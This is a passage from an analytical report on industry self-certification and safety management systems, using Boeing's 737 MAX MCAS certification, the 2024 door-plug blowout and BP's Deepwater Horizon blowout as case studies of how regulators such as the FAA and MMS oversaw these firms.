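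One slow response in a simulator does not show how often airline pilots would respond slowly. But if a single bad sensor could cause the failure and a slow response could make it catastrophic, Boeing had good reason to test its assumption about pilot response times or use both sensors.

### The redesign

Boeing at first intended MCAS to work only at high speeds. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's programme managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser up to about 2.5 degrees per activation instead of 0.6.

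Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which included only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, but Boeing did not redo the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

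Two other shortcuts made the danger harder to see. Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave false readings. Boeing already considered that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, the analysis did not cover the effects of a single false reading, a much more likely failure.

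Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would restore the stabiliser to its proper position each time. But MCAS reset whenever a pilot used and released the trim switch on the controls. If the sensor still gave a false reading five seconds later, the software moved the stabiliser again by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. After several activations, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling back on the control column.

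Within the FAA, only the test pilots knew about the redesign, because it affected tests they took part in. They did not tell other offices, and Boeing did not update the certification plans or notify the office that oversaw its delegates. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), an aviation news report on the inspector general's timeline, says Boeing failed to submit documents on MCAS's increased power to lower the nose.

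Hours after its managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the approval. Boeing's own chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, told the investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

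### What the authorized representatives did

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the total could have approached $400 million.

At a June 2013 meeting, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee's staff replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use.

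In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings, the two problems that later combined in both crashes. Colleagues discounted the concerns. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", although it made minor adjustments. Nobody passed the concerns to the FAA, and representatives had no specific duty to do so.

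The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled the warning on more than 80% of the fleet. Although the FAA did not consider the warning critical to safety, it was part of the approved design, so the rules required a working one on every aircraft. In 2017 a representative nevertheless agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash.

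In a November 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show how many findings of compliance were wrong as a result. Pressure also does not fully explain what happened in 2016, because the representative did raise a concern. It went no further because Boeing found that MCAS met the written requirements.

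### The sensors, the mechanics and the crews

Indonesian investigators found that an earlier repair had left the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor miscalibrated. A mechanic had installed it the day before the crash, and the investigators could not confirm that anyone had tested it properly afterwards. Photographs the mechanic offered as proof of the work showed a different aircraft.

MCAS activated on the next flight too. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the stabiliser had moved unexpectedly or that the crew had cut its power. The crew who flew the aircraft the following morning did not have this information, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before they crashed.

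After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Despite the revised procedure, the crew of the Ethiopian flight lost control after MCAS activated four times. Ethiopian investigators blamed the aircraft's design in their final report, published in December 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had contributed, but said the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance and that correct use of the existing procedures would have saved the aircraft.

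Hazard classes are meant to allow for sensor failures and differences between crews, even if better maintenance could have prevented the Lion Air crash and the crew of the previous flight recovered. The FAA's (2020) conditions for letting the MAX fly again reflect this purpose. Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors, activate only once for each high reading and leave the pilots enough control to raise the nose. The agency also decided that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

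### Competing diagnoses

The House Committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They attributed the weak oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They also thought the ODA gave representatives an inherent conflict of interest because they worked for the company they were supposed to check.

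Their best evidence of regulatory capture has little to do with delegation. FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing on at least two safety issues, the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. In an FAA survey, 56% of the certification staff who responded thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of employees in the wider safety organisation responded, and people with grievances may have been more likely to do so.

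Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, dismissed the House report as partisan and wanted Congress to rely on expert recommendations instead. He and a colleague had responded earlier to the inspector general's timeline in a statement carried by AJOT. They said the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing needed to re-evaluate.

Republicans as well as Democrats criticized the FAA. Staff working for Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The tests took place after both crashes, while the FAA was recertifying the MAX.

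The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" as long as the regulator stays engaged, but it thought the FAA had not done so. The agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, and its Boeing office may have been short of experienced staff. The team believed that FAA specialists would probably have obtained a safer design if they had been involved in certifying MCAS.

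The Special Committee was the most favourable to the existing system. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, and that the FAA had chosen an appropriate level of involvement in each part. It recommended better analysis of how pilots behave and a compulsory SMS for manufacturers, but warned against dismantling delegation. The committee described its approach as collaborative rather than investigatory, so its account is less useful for deciding who was at fault. The process could also have been inadequate even if everyone followed it, as the committee concluded they had.

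### Delegation, fragmented review or weak rules

The evidence is mixed on whether delegation was the main fault, because it is unclear whether keeping the work inside the FAA would have made a large difference. According to the Special Committee, the FAA kept approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating it. FAA engineers would have used the same four-second guidance, and Boeing had not told them about the redesign or the simulator test. However, an FAA engineer who was still responsible for MCAS would have had more opportunity to ask what had changed, and would not have worked for a company with a contract that penalised simulator training.

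Ending delegation would also require many more staff. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours making every finding on the MCAS repairs itself. At 1,800 hours a year, that would have occupied all 24 engineers in its Boeing office for almost 17 months, on changes to one aircraft. The workload during a grounding is not typical, but the FAA could not have checked whole airliners this way with that many engineers.

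Fragmented review explains more of what went wrong with the redesign. Some people at the FAA had the necessary information, but those deciding what pilots needed to know and those overseeing the safety assessment did not. Boeing made this worse by describing MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists with the full details would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser and discovered that it could overpower the pilots' controls.

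The rules were also weak. They let Boeing base its assumed pilot reaction time on guidance for test pilots. They directed attention to what Boeing had changed and what those changes affected. This left out the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as on the previous model, even though a bad reading could now do more damage. The Special Committee adds that the rules did not require tests of MCAS that combined mechanical failures with human errors.

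It is uncertain whether the MAX satisfied all the rules, as Boeing and the FAA maintained it did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to re-examine the aircraft's compliance with three of them. The review team also thought that MCAS and related functions might count as a system for identifying or protecting against a stall. If so, they would not meet the FAA's guidance for such systems, because a single failure could trigger them. A more independent reviewer might therefore have found grounds to object under the existing rules.

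The fault that led most directly to the crashes was Boeing's failure to reassess the risks of MCAS after the redesign. Delegation and fragmented review then made it unlikely that anyone outside Boeing would notice. On this reading, the MAX shows that a regulator cannot rely on a firm's hazard analysis unless its own staff see the assumptions and hear about major changes, but it does not show that firms should never certify their own work. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of delegates often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors instead of risks to critical systems, a weakness like that of the early HACCP inspections.

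### Europe's alternative

In the European Union, a company that designs airliners must hold a design organisation approval. To get one, it must show the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that it has a system for controlling its design work, with independent checks of whether each design complies. EASA audits the system, then decides how closely to examine each part of a new design based on how novel and complex it is, how serious a failure would be and how well the company has performed.

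Company engineers also do much of the checking in Europe, but they act for the company, whereas their American counterparts act for the regulator. The European arrangement is closer to management-based regulation because it makes the quality of the company's design process a separate legal requirement. It also makes responsibility clearer, since nobody has to serve an employer and a regulator at once. The engineers still face commercial pressure, because they depend on the company for their jobs.

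The MAX offers one small test of the European approach, because EASA reviewed the aircraft before accepting the FAA's certificate. EASA recommended that Boeing hand over its analysis of single and multiple failures, which Boeing treated as an internal document. The request was sensible, but the analysis considered only the worst combination of sensor faults, so a reviewer would still have had to notice that it left out the danger of a single false reading. EASA accepted the MAX without discovering the problem with MCAS.

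### The 2020 reform

Congress kept delegation but tightened control over it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, enacted on December 27, 2020, requires the FAA to approve each authorized representative individually and prohibits a company's supervisors from interfering with representatives' work for the FAA. Except for routine tasks, the FAA also may not delegate findings on a critical design feature of an airliner until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about how people will behave.

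Other provisions address gaps in the FAA's knowledge. Manufacturers must disclose the details and failure modes of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any poor handling they have corrected with software. These duties would have covered MCAS. For new airliner projects, the FAA must assemble a team of specialists from different disciplines, which should reduce the chance that one office knows about a change and another does not.

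The act also required the FAA to get a safety assessment from manufacturers for every significant design change, one that accounts for effects on the whole aircraft and realistic pilot response times. It directed the agency to start writing a rule that would make manufacturers run a safety management system (SMS).

Congress soon relaxed one of the stricter provisions. The act prohibited the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 if they lacked a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The 737 had no such system, and Boeing had not yet obtained certificates for two more versions of the MAX. Congress exempted both versions that month, on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet.

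The act is mainly about how the FAA approves designs, but a factory mistake caused a panel called a door plug to blow out of a 737 MAX in January 2024. Bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing.

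## Safety management at Boeing after the crashes

Boeing agreed to run a safety management system (SMS) in a settlement with the FAA that took effect on January 1, 2016, more than a year before the FAA approved the MAX and long before Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to have one. Boeing's record since then is evidence on whether requiring an SMS fixes a firm's safety problems, but it comes from one company, and for most of the period Boeing was either bound only by a contract or not required to have an SMS.

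### The 2015 settlement

The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) closed 13 enforcement cases, most of them about problems that Boeing had apparently failed to correct. Boeing's airliner division adopted a safety management system (SMS) plan that treated design, planning, production and maintenance as one system. The division agreed to use the plan in all its work to comply with the FAA's design, production and delegation rules.

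From April 2016, Boeing had to run the FAA's own risk model on every safety issue that its safety boards or the FAA identified, and submit the results within ten business days. It had to name the executives responsible for compliance, consider compliance when evaluating managers, and audit suppliers to see whether they were accepting unfinished work. Boeing also agreed to yearly targets for the quality and punctuality of its submissions to the FAA, although the public copy omits the numbers.

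Boeing paid $12 million at the start and risked up to $24 million more over five years if it broke its commitments. The FAA alone decided the amount, and Boeing could not appeal. In February 2021, after the five years had ended, the FAA (2021) announced a deferred penalty of $5.4 million because Boeing had missed some of its targets and some managers had not given compliance enough priority. Boeing paid another $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on its authorized representatives.

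These sums were small compared with the money at stake in a single design decision. The deferred penalty would have covered the simulator-training discount that Boeing had promised Southwest on at most 24 aircraft, and the amount the FAA charged would have covered it on five. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that faces such a low penalty for not implementing its plan will leave the expensive repairs undone. The comparison is rough, because other violations carried separate penalties. The FAA deferred penalties again in a later settlement over parts that did not match their approved design. *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* reports that Boeing would owe up to $10.1 million more if it missed deadlines for corrective action.

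In March 2016, less than three months after the first settlement took effect, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Under a working SMS, such a change prompts a new risk assessment, which Boeing did not do. Boeing was still building its SMS, which the FAA did not accept as implemented until 2020, so the crashes are weak evidence about how a mature system would have performed. They do show that a company can make the kind of mistake an SMS is meant to catch during the years it spends setting one up.

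### What employees knew about the system

The 2020 act required an expert panel, which included NASA and FAA specialists, to review how aircraft makers with delegated powers managed safety. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, from line workers to senior executives. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

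The panel found that Boeing's written procedures matched the international and FAA frameworks for a safety management system (SMS), but many employees could not show that they knew what the system was for or how it worked. The documents were complicated and kept changing, and Boeing's only explanation for one revision of its main SMS manual was "Major Rewrite". The company counted how many people had completed SMS training but did not measure what they had learned. Employees doubted that the system would last, and some believed it should run alongside the older safety processes without disturbing them.

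This comes close to paper compliance, but the panel also reported that Boeing's training had moved from abstract principles to realistic scenarios. It found that a programme that taught volunteers to explain the SMS to their colleagues was working well.

Fear of retaliation was a more serious obstacle. A manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also be assigned to investigate that employee's safety report. Employees doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's reporting portal, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. Boeing did not consistently record those conversations in its safety management system. A reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against authorized representatives, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

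These findings complicate the premise that firms know their own risks better than the regulator does. At Boeing, individual employees held much of the knowledge, and decision-makers could learn of it only if those employees thought it was safe and worthwhile to speak up.

*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) relied mostly on qualitative evidence. It did not report what share of interviewees gave each answer. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which seems more likely to have made them cautious than to have made them exaggerate. The FAA accepted all 53 of the report's recommendations.

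### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost its left door plug about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers removed four bolts to open the plug on September 18, 2023, so that others could repair nearby rivets. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody created one. Workers closed the plug the next day without the bolts, and nobody inspected it. The plug then moved upward by fractions of an inch over the aircraft's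 first months of flights, until it came free.

The NTSB's full report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), describes a procedure that Boeing knew was not working. The procedure was more than 50 pages long and gave more exceptions than instructions about when to use it. Boeing revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, often adding clarifications that made it harder to follow. From 2018 to 2023, it came up in 16 regulatory compliance issues, nine of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. Starting in 2020, Boeing also sent employees 12 alerts about it, usually by email.

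In June 2023, three months before the workers opened the plug, Boeing began a formal risk review of parts removal under its SMS, but it had not finished the review when the plug blew out. The NTSB concluded that the SMS was immature, lacked formal FAA oversight and "did not proactively identify the risk" of the mistake. The June review suggests, however, that Boeing had noticed the general problem but its system was too slow to change what happened on the factory floor. An inspector who checked only whether Boeing had identified the hazard would have missed that delay.

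The NTSB interviewed 15 people who worked on or supervised the 737 line, including some contractors. None could explain what an SMS was, and most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work. Because the sample was small, the NTSB prepared a wider survey. A seven-week strike delayed the survey, and the NTSB then abandoned it because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. The NTSB therefore could not determine whether pressure on the production line had contributed. Most of the interviewees who mentioned pressure did not consider it undue.

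The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. It still expected a fully developed safety management system (SMS) under FAA oversight to help, and recommended an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. At the board's meeting in June 2025, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but that the company had more to do (OPB, 2025).

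### What the FAA had checked

According to the NTSB, FAA surveillance was lacking because no regulation required Boeing to have an SMS. Under the settlement, though, the FAA could demand documents and impose penalties until the end of 2020. Those powers expired at about the time Boeing finished implementing its SMS.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA had audited Boeing's safety management system (SMS) once, in June 2021, and found no violations. Because the FAA did no further formal reviews, it did not notice that Boeing was leaving out important data. Boeing handled manufacturing faults through a separate quality system that did not feed into the SMS, although the settlement had called for one integrated system for learning from violations.

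The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, although its policy required only 54. But inspectors chose what to audit based on their experience and whatever was happening that day, and they rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays. They recorded 107 violations related to inspection and testing at the 737 plant and classified only three as systemic. One that they classified as isolated was a fault in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft.

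The FAA did not require Boeing to find the root cause of a fault classified as isolated. Inspectors also did not have to check whether suppliers had completed a "first article inspection", which tests whether a production process can make a part that matches the design. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a complete first article inspection, and the FAA manager who oversaw the aircraft's production did not know this.

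The FAA agreed to all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations. One was to evaluate Boeing's safety management system periodically, including its links to the quality system. Another was to set measurable criteria for returning delegated powers to Boeing, because the FAA could not produce any when the auditors asked.

The failure at Boeing therefore has more than one explanation. Boeing had signed an enforceable agreement to build its SMS, so the system was not wholly voluntary. But the penalties were modest, and the FAA barely checked the system once it was running. Boeing's experience is strong evidence that an SMS can pass a regulator's document review and still not reach the people who build the aircraft. It is much weaker evidence about how well an SMS works when a regulator inspects it regularly and can enforce it.

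### A rule for manufacturers

In 2009 the FAA first asked for comments on requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS). Boeing replied that it supported the principles but expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance. It preferred that companies adopt such systems voluntarily, which it said would make regulation unnecessary. In 2015 the FAA issued an SMS rule that covered airlines but not manufacturers.

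The FAA's *Safety Management Systems*, the final rule that Congress had ordered in 2020, extended the duty to manufacturers that hold both the design and production approvals for the same product, and to companies that license their designs to other manufacturers. The FAA published the rule on April 26, 2024, and it took effect on May 28. Existing manufacturers such as Boeing had until November 28, 2024, to submit an implementation plan and have until May 28, 2027, to carry it out.

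The rule gives the FAA a permanent legal basis for inspecting a manufacturer's SMS, whereas the settlement provided one for only five years. It also requires a code of ethics making clear that safety is the organisation's "highest priority", according to the FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes* (2024). The expert panel had seen this wording in the draft and warned that the FAA might find it hard to regulate how companies put it into practice. Boeing's policy had called safety its "top priority" in 2022, but the panel found no objective evidence of a commitment that matched Boeing's description.

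Much will depend on the inspectors. Most of those the NTSB interviewed had not yet attended SMS training. In its reply to the inspector general, the FAA said it aims to improve the software inspectors use to plan audits and track violations by September 2027, and to train them to use it by March 2028, both after Boeing's deadline.

### Who signs for each aircraft

Each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate, in addition to the type certificate for its design. The FAA had let Boeing's authorized representatives issue airworthiness certificates, but resumed issuing them itself for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022.

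In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to return the power to Boeing, citing a steady improvement in quality. The inspector general analysed the same inspection data for the 737 and found that the average number of problems per aircraft had been rising by 0.091 a month, or by nearly three over the 31 months from December 2020 to July 2023. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out.

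The FAA could also put pressure on Boeing through the renewal of its ODA. In May 2022 it extended the authorization for three years instead of the usual five, and said it expected Boeing to have implemented its SMS effectively before the next renewal. Senator Maria Cantwell, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), asked the FAA to show that Boeing had met this condition. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the ODA for another three years.

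From September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks. It let Boeing issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026.

Having Boeing's representatives and FAA inspectors work alternate weeks was a sensible way to test whether the representatives were more lenient. The aircraft came from the same factories over the same months, so changes in production quality should have affected both groups' findings about equally. If the representatives had been overlooking faults, they should have reported fewer than the inspectors did. The comparison gave officials much better evidence than they had in 2023, although the FAA published no figures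 with its decision.

The comparison is limited even as a test of the final check. Boeing's representatives knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and they may feel more pressure now that the trial is over, because the certificate is the last step before delivery. Rare faults are also hard to detect this way. Suppose each group contained 200 aircraft, and one aircraft in 500 had a dangerous fault that FAA inspectors always caught and Boeing's representatives always missed. The chance that the FAA's group contained no such aircraft is (499/500)²⁰⁰, or about 67%, so the trial would probably have shown no difference.

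The two groups may also have agreed because both missed the same faults. In 2023 only FAA employees were issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so one of them must have issued the certificate for the aircraft that lost its door plug. The FAA had taken over the final check from Boeing but still did not catch the missing bolts. This is the best argument for the FAA's decision, since inspectors who no longer sign for every aircraft can spend more time watching the earlier stages of assembly, where the mistake occurred. The FAA says its inspectors will do this, and will also assess Boeing's SMS and whether employees can report problems without fear.

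The trial could not test the assumptions behind a design, because the final check compares an aircraft with its approved design. The danger of MCAS was in the design itself, so every MAX built before the crashes had the same flaw. An FAA inspector and a Boeing representative could each have checked one of these aircraft perfectly, reached comparable findings, and found nothing wrong with MCAS. Preventing another such error depends on the 2020 act's requirements for disclosing and reviewing designs, and on whether Boeing's engineers use the SMS when they change a design.

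## Offshore drilling and Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. The blowout killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in US history. BP was the operator, the company legally responsible for the well. It had hired the rig and most of the crew from Transocean, and Halliburton cemented the well.

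Boeing had signed an agreement to build a safety management system (SMS) before the MAX crashes. BP had no legal duty to have one before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, because the government issued its rule on Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) six months afterward. Offshore drilling therefore allows a comparison between a long period in which the government only encouraged companies to manage their risks and more than a decade in which it has required them to.

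### Two decades of encouragement

In 1969 a blowout off Santa Barbara, California, spilled up to 100,000 barrels of oil. The Interior Department responded with new rules for testing safety equipment and began to require its approval of exploration and production plans (Hunter and McQueen-Borden, 2016, *From Santa Barbara to Macondo to SEMS*). By 2010 the department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, still relied mainly on prescriptive rules for equipment and operations.

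The agency had known about the weakness of this approach for 20 years. In 1990 a National Research Council panel warned that prescriptive rules had forced the industry into a "compliance mentality", which did little to help companies find all their risks. The agency worked on a response with the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. *Latest SEMs News*, a history by BSEE, one of MMS's successors, recounts that the API published Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75) in May 1993. RP 75 describes a full SMS, from hazard analysis and training to audits. MMS endorsed it and spent the next decade and a half promoting it through seminars, letters and workshops.

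Voluntary adoption of RP 75 declined after 1998, when operators responsible for 98% of offshore production said they had a management system based on it. By 2006 the figure was about 60%. In 2009 only 54% of operators had such a system, and some of those systems left out parts of RP 75. The 2009 figure counts operators rather than production, so it is not directly comparable with the others. These figures come from *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), in which BOEMRE, the immediate successor to MMS, made the standard compulsory.

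MMS had first asked for comments on a mandatory system in May 2006. In June 2009 it proposed to require four elements of RP 75: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures and mechanical integrity (keeping critical equipment sound). It had reviewed 33 accident investigations, 1,443 incident analyses and 3,132 citations, and had traced most accidents to failures in those four areas.

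Most comments on the proposal opposed it. Companies said their safety record was excellent, that a compulsory programme would prevent no more accidents than a voluntary one, and that the rule would mainly produce paperwork. The comment period closed in September 2009, and MMS had not issued a final rule when the Macondo well blew out seven months later.

### The last days at Macondo

BP had finished drilling and was preparing the well for temporary abandonment, sealing it so that the Deepwater Horizon could leave and another rig could come later to produce the oil. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) traces the disaster to several flawed decisions by the operator, the drilling contractor and the service companies, which pressed on "despite indications of increasing hazard". The National Commission that President Obama appointed to investigate described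 those decisions in detail in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*.

The cement at the bottom of the well was supposed to keep oil and gas out. Because the surrounding rock fractured easily, BP and Halliburton used a small volume of light cement foamed with nitrogen. Foamed cement has to stay stable until it sets. Only one of Halliburton's four laboratory tests indicated that this mixture would, and the commission could not establish that even Halliburton had that result before the crew pumped the cement. BP was reassured because as much fluid had come out of the well as had gone in. This suggested that cement had not leaked into the rock, but did not show that it had sealed the well. BP then sent home a team of contractors who could have evaluated the cement more directly.

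BP's engineers also rewrote the abandonment procedure several times in the final week, and the rig received the last version on the morning of the blowout. Under that version, the crew would replace heavy drilling mud with seawater, down to about 3,000 feet below the sea floor, before setting a second cement plug. The mud's weight had been holding back the oil and gas. Without it, the only barriers would be the untested cement at the bottom of the well and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor.

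The crew could check the cement with a negative pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well below that of the oil and gas outside, then closing the well. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. On April 20 the pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Some of those present attributed this to a "bladder effect", the supposed pressure of the mud above the blowout preventer on the fluid below. The crew repeated the test on a second pipe connected to the same well, saw no flow and declared the test a success, without explaining why the results differed. Neither BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for interpreting the test.

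The crew then pumped out more of the mud. They did not notice that oil and gas were entering the well until mud spilled onto the rig floor. The blowout preventer failed to seal the well.

Each company held information that the others needed. Halliburton had the laboratory results, BP's engineers knew how difficult the cement job had been, and the people on the rig had to interpret the pressure test without knowing all of this. Four months earlier, a Transocean crew in the North Sea had nearly lost control of a well after a successful negative pressure test made them less watchful. Transocean wrote up the incident, but the commission found no sign that the lesson had reached the Deepwater Horizon.

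On the day of the blowout, BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused someone to miss a day's work. According to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), some investigations found that the companies had strong programmes for preventing everyday injuries but paid too little attention to process safety, the prevention of major accidents. BP had already had an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and major pipeline spills in Alaska in 2006.

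A good injury record is a poor guide to the risk of a blowout, because precautions against injury, such as handrails and hard hats, do not keep gas out of a well. Blowouts are so rare that even seven years without one would have been weak evidence that Deepwater Horizon was safe.

### What the regulator approved

MMS approved the well's design and later changes to it. On April 16, four days before the blowout, BP applied for permission to abandon the well temporarily, and MMS agreed the same day. The approval included an exception for the second cement plug, which the rules normally required within 1,000 feet of the sea floor.

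MMS did not assess how BP's changes affected the overall risk. No federal rule required the negative pressure test, and nobody at MMS had to see its results. If the crew had needed a regulator's agreement to continue, the National Academies think the data might have revealed that oil and gas could enter the well.

It is uncertain whether the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had staff who would have noticed problems. In the Gulf it had about one inspector for every 54 facilities, compared with one for every five in the Pacific region. It had not produced an analysis of offshore incidents since the one for 2000. Its successor agency investigated and concluded that MMS had no comprehensive rules for deepwater technology or well design. It also found evidence that the companies had broken some of the existing rules.

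### Did management-based regulation fail?

Macondo was arguably not a failure of management-based regulation, because no such regulation was in force. The government had only a voluntary standard, a proposed regulation and a set of equipment rules. No rule required BP to have a safety management system.

BP had a management system, but it did not prevent the blowout. BOEMRE assumed that the most active operators would pay nothing to set up the systems it was about to require, because they all already had one. BP was then the largest producer in the deepwater Gulf. If MMS had completed its 2009 proposal before the blowout, BP could probably have complied on paper with little effort.

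The National Commission's findings help explain why BP's system did not work. Engineers carefully reviewed the original well design, and BP had a formal process for approving later design changes. But changes to procedures in the last weeks and days typically received neither kind of review. The Macondo team appears to have made them without a formal risk analysis, just as Boeing expanded MCAS without redoing its safety assessment. The commission called the root cause "a failure of industry management".

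A mandatory system could have closed this gap, since management of change was one of the four elements in the 2009 proposal. But BP already had a policy on change, so someone from outside would have had to examine how BP handled the final week of a well, not just check that the policy existed.

Macondo is good evidence that voluntary safety management is unreliable, even at a large company with recent experience of disasters. It is also evidence against rules that require only that a company have a safety management system. It cannot show how well an enforced rule would have worked. It does not support prescriptive rules in general either, because the most detailed part of the regime did not require the most important test, the negative pressure test. That omission was easy to fix once the accident had exposed it, and Interior made the test compulsory in a separate rule in October 2010.

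### An agency with two jobs

MMS leased the seabed, collected the government's revenue from it and enforced drilling safety. The Interior Department had originally separated these jobs. From the 1950s, according to Hunter and McQueen-Borden, one bureau issued leases and collected royalties while the US Geological Survey supervised the drilling. The department combined the jobs in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficiency.

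The National Commission thought MMS had a conflict of interest because it handled leasing, revenue and safety together, and strict safety enforcement could delay drilling and reduce revenue. The Interior Department abolished MMS within weeks of the blowout. After an interim period under the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), the department gave leasing to one bureau, revenue to another office, and safety to the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which opened in October 2011.

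The National Academies wrote in 2023 that they had seen no compelling evidence that MMS or BSEE had acted inappropriately in overseeing the industry. This seems generous to MMS. In May 2010 Interior's inspector general reported that inspectors at a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. This is a sign of regulatory capture, but moving royalty collection to a separate office would not have prevented it. The evidence that MMS lacked expertise is much stronger than the evidence that a desire for revenue influenced its decisions on Macondo.

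### The SEMS rules

BOEMRE published the SEMS rule on October 15, 2010, and gave operators until November 15, 2011, to comply. The rule made all 13 sections of RP 75 compulsory instead of the four elements MMS had proposed. It holds the operator accountable for the safety of the whole facility. Contractors do not need their own SEMS, but the operator must check that they have safe working practices and the necessary skills. Some commenters considered drilling more hazardous than production but argued that the approach suited production platforms better than drilling rigs. BOEMRE applied the rule to both platforms and rigs.

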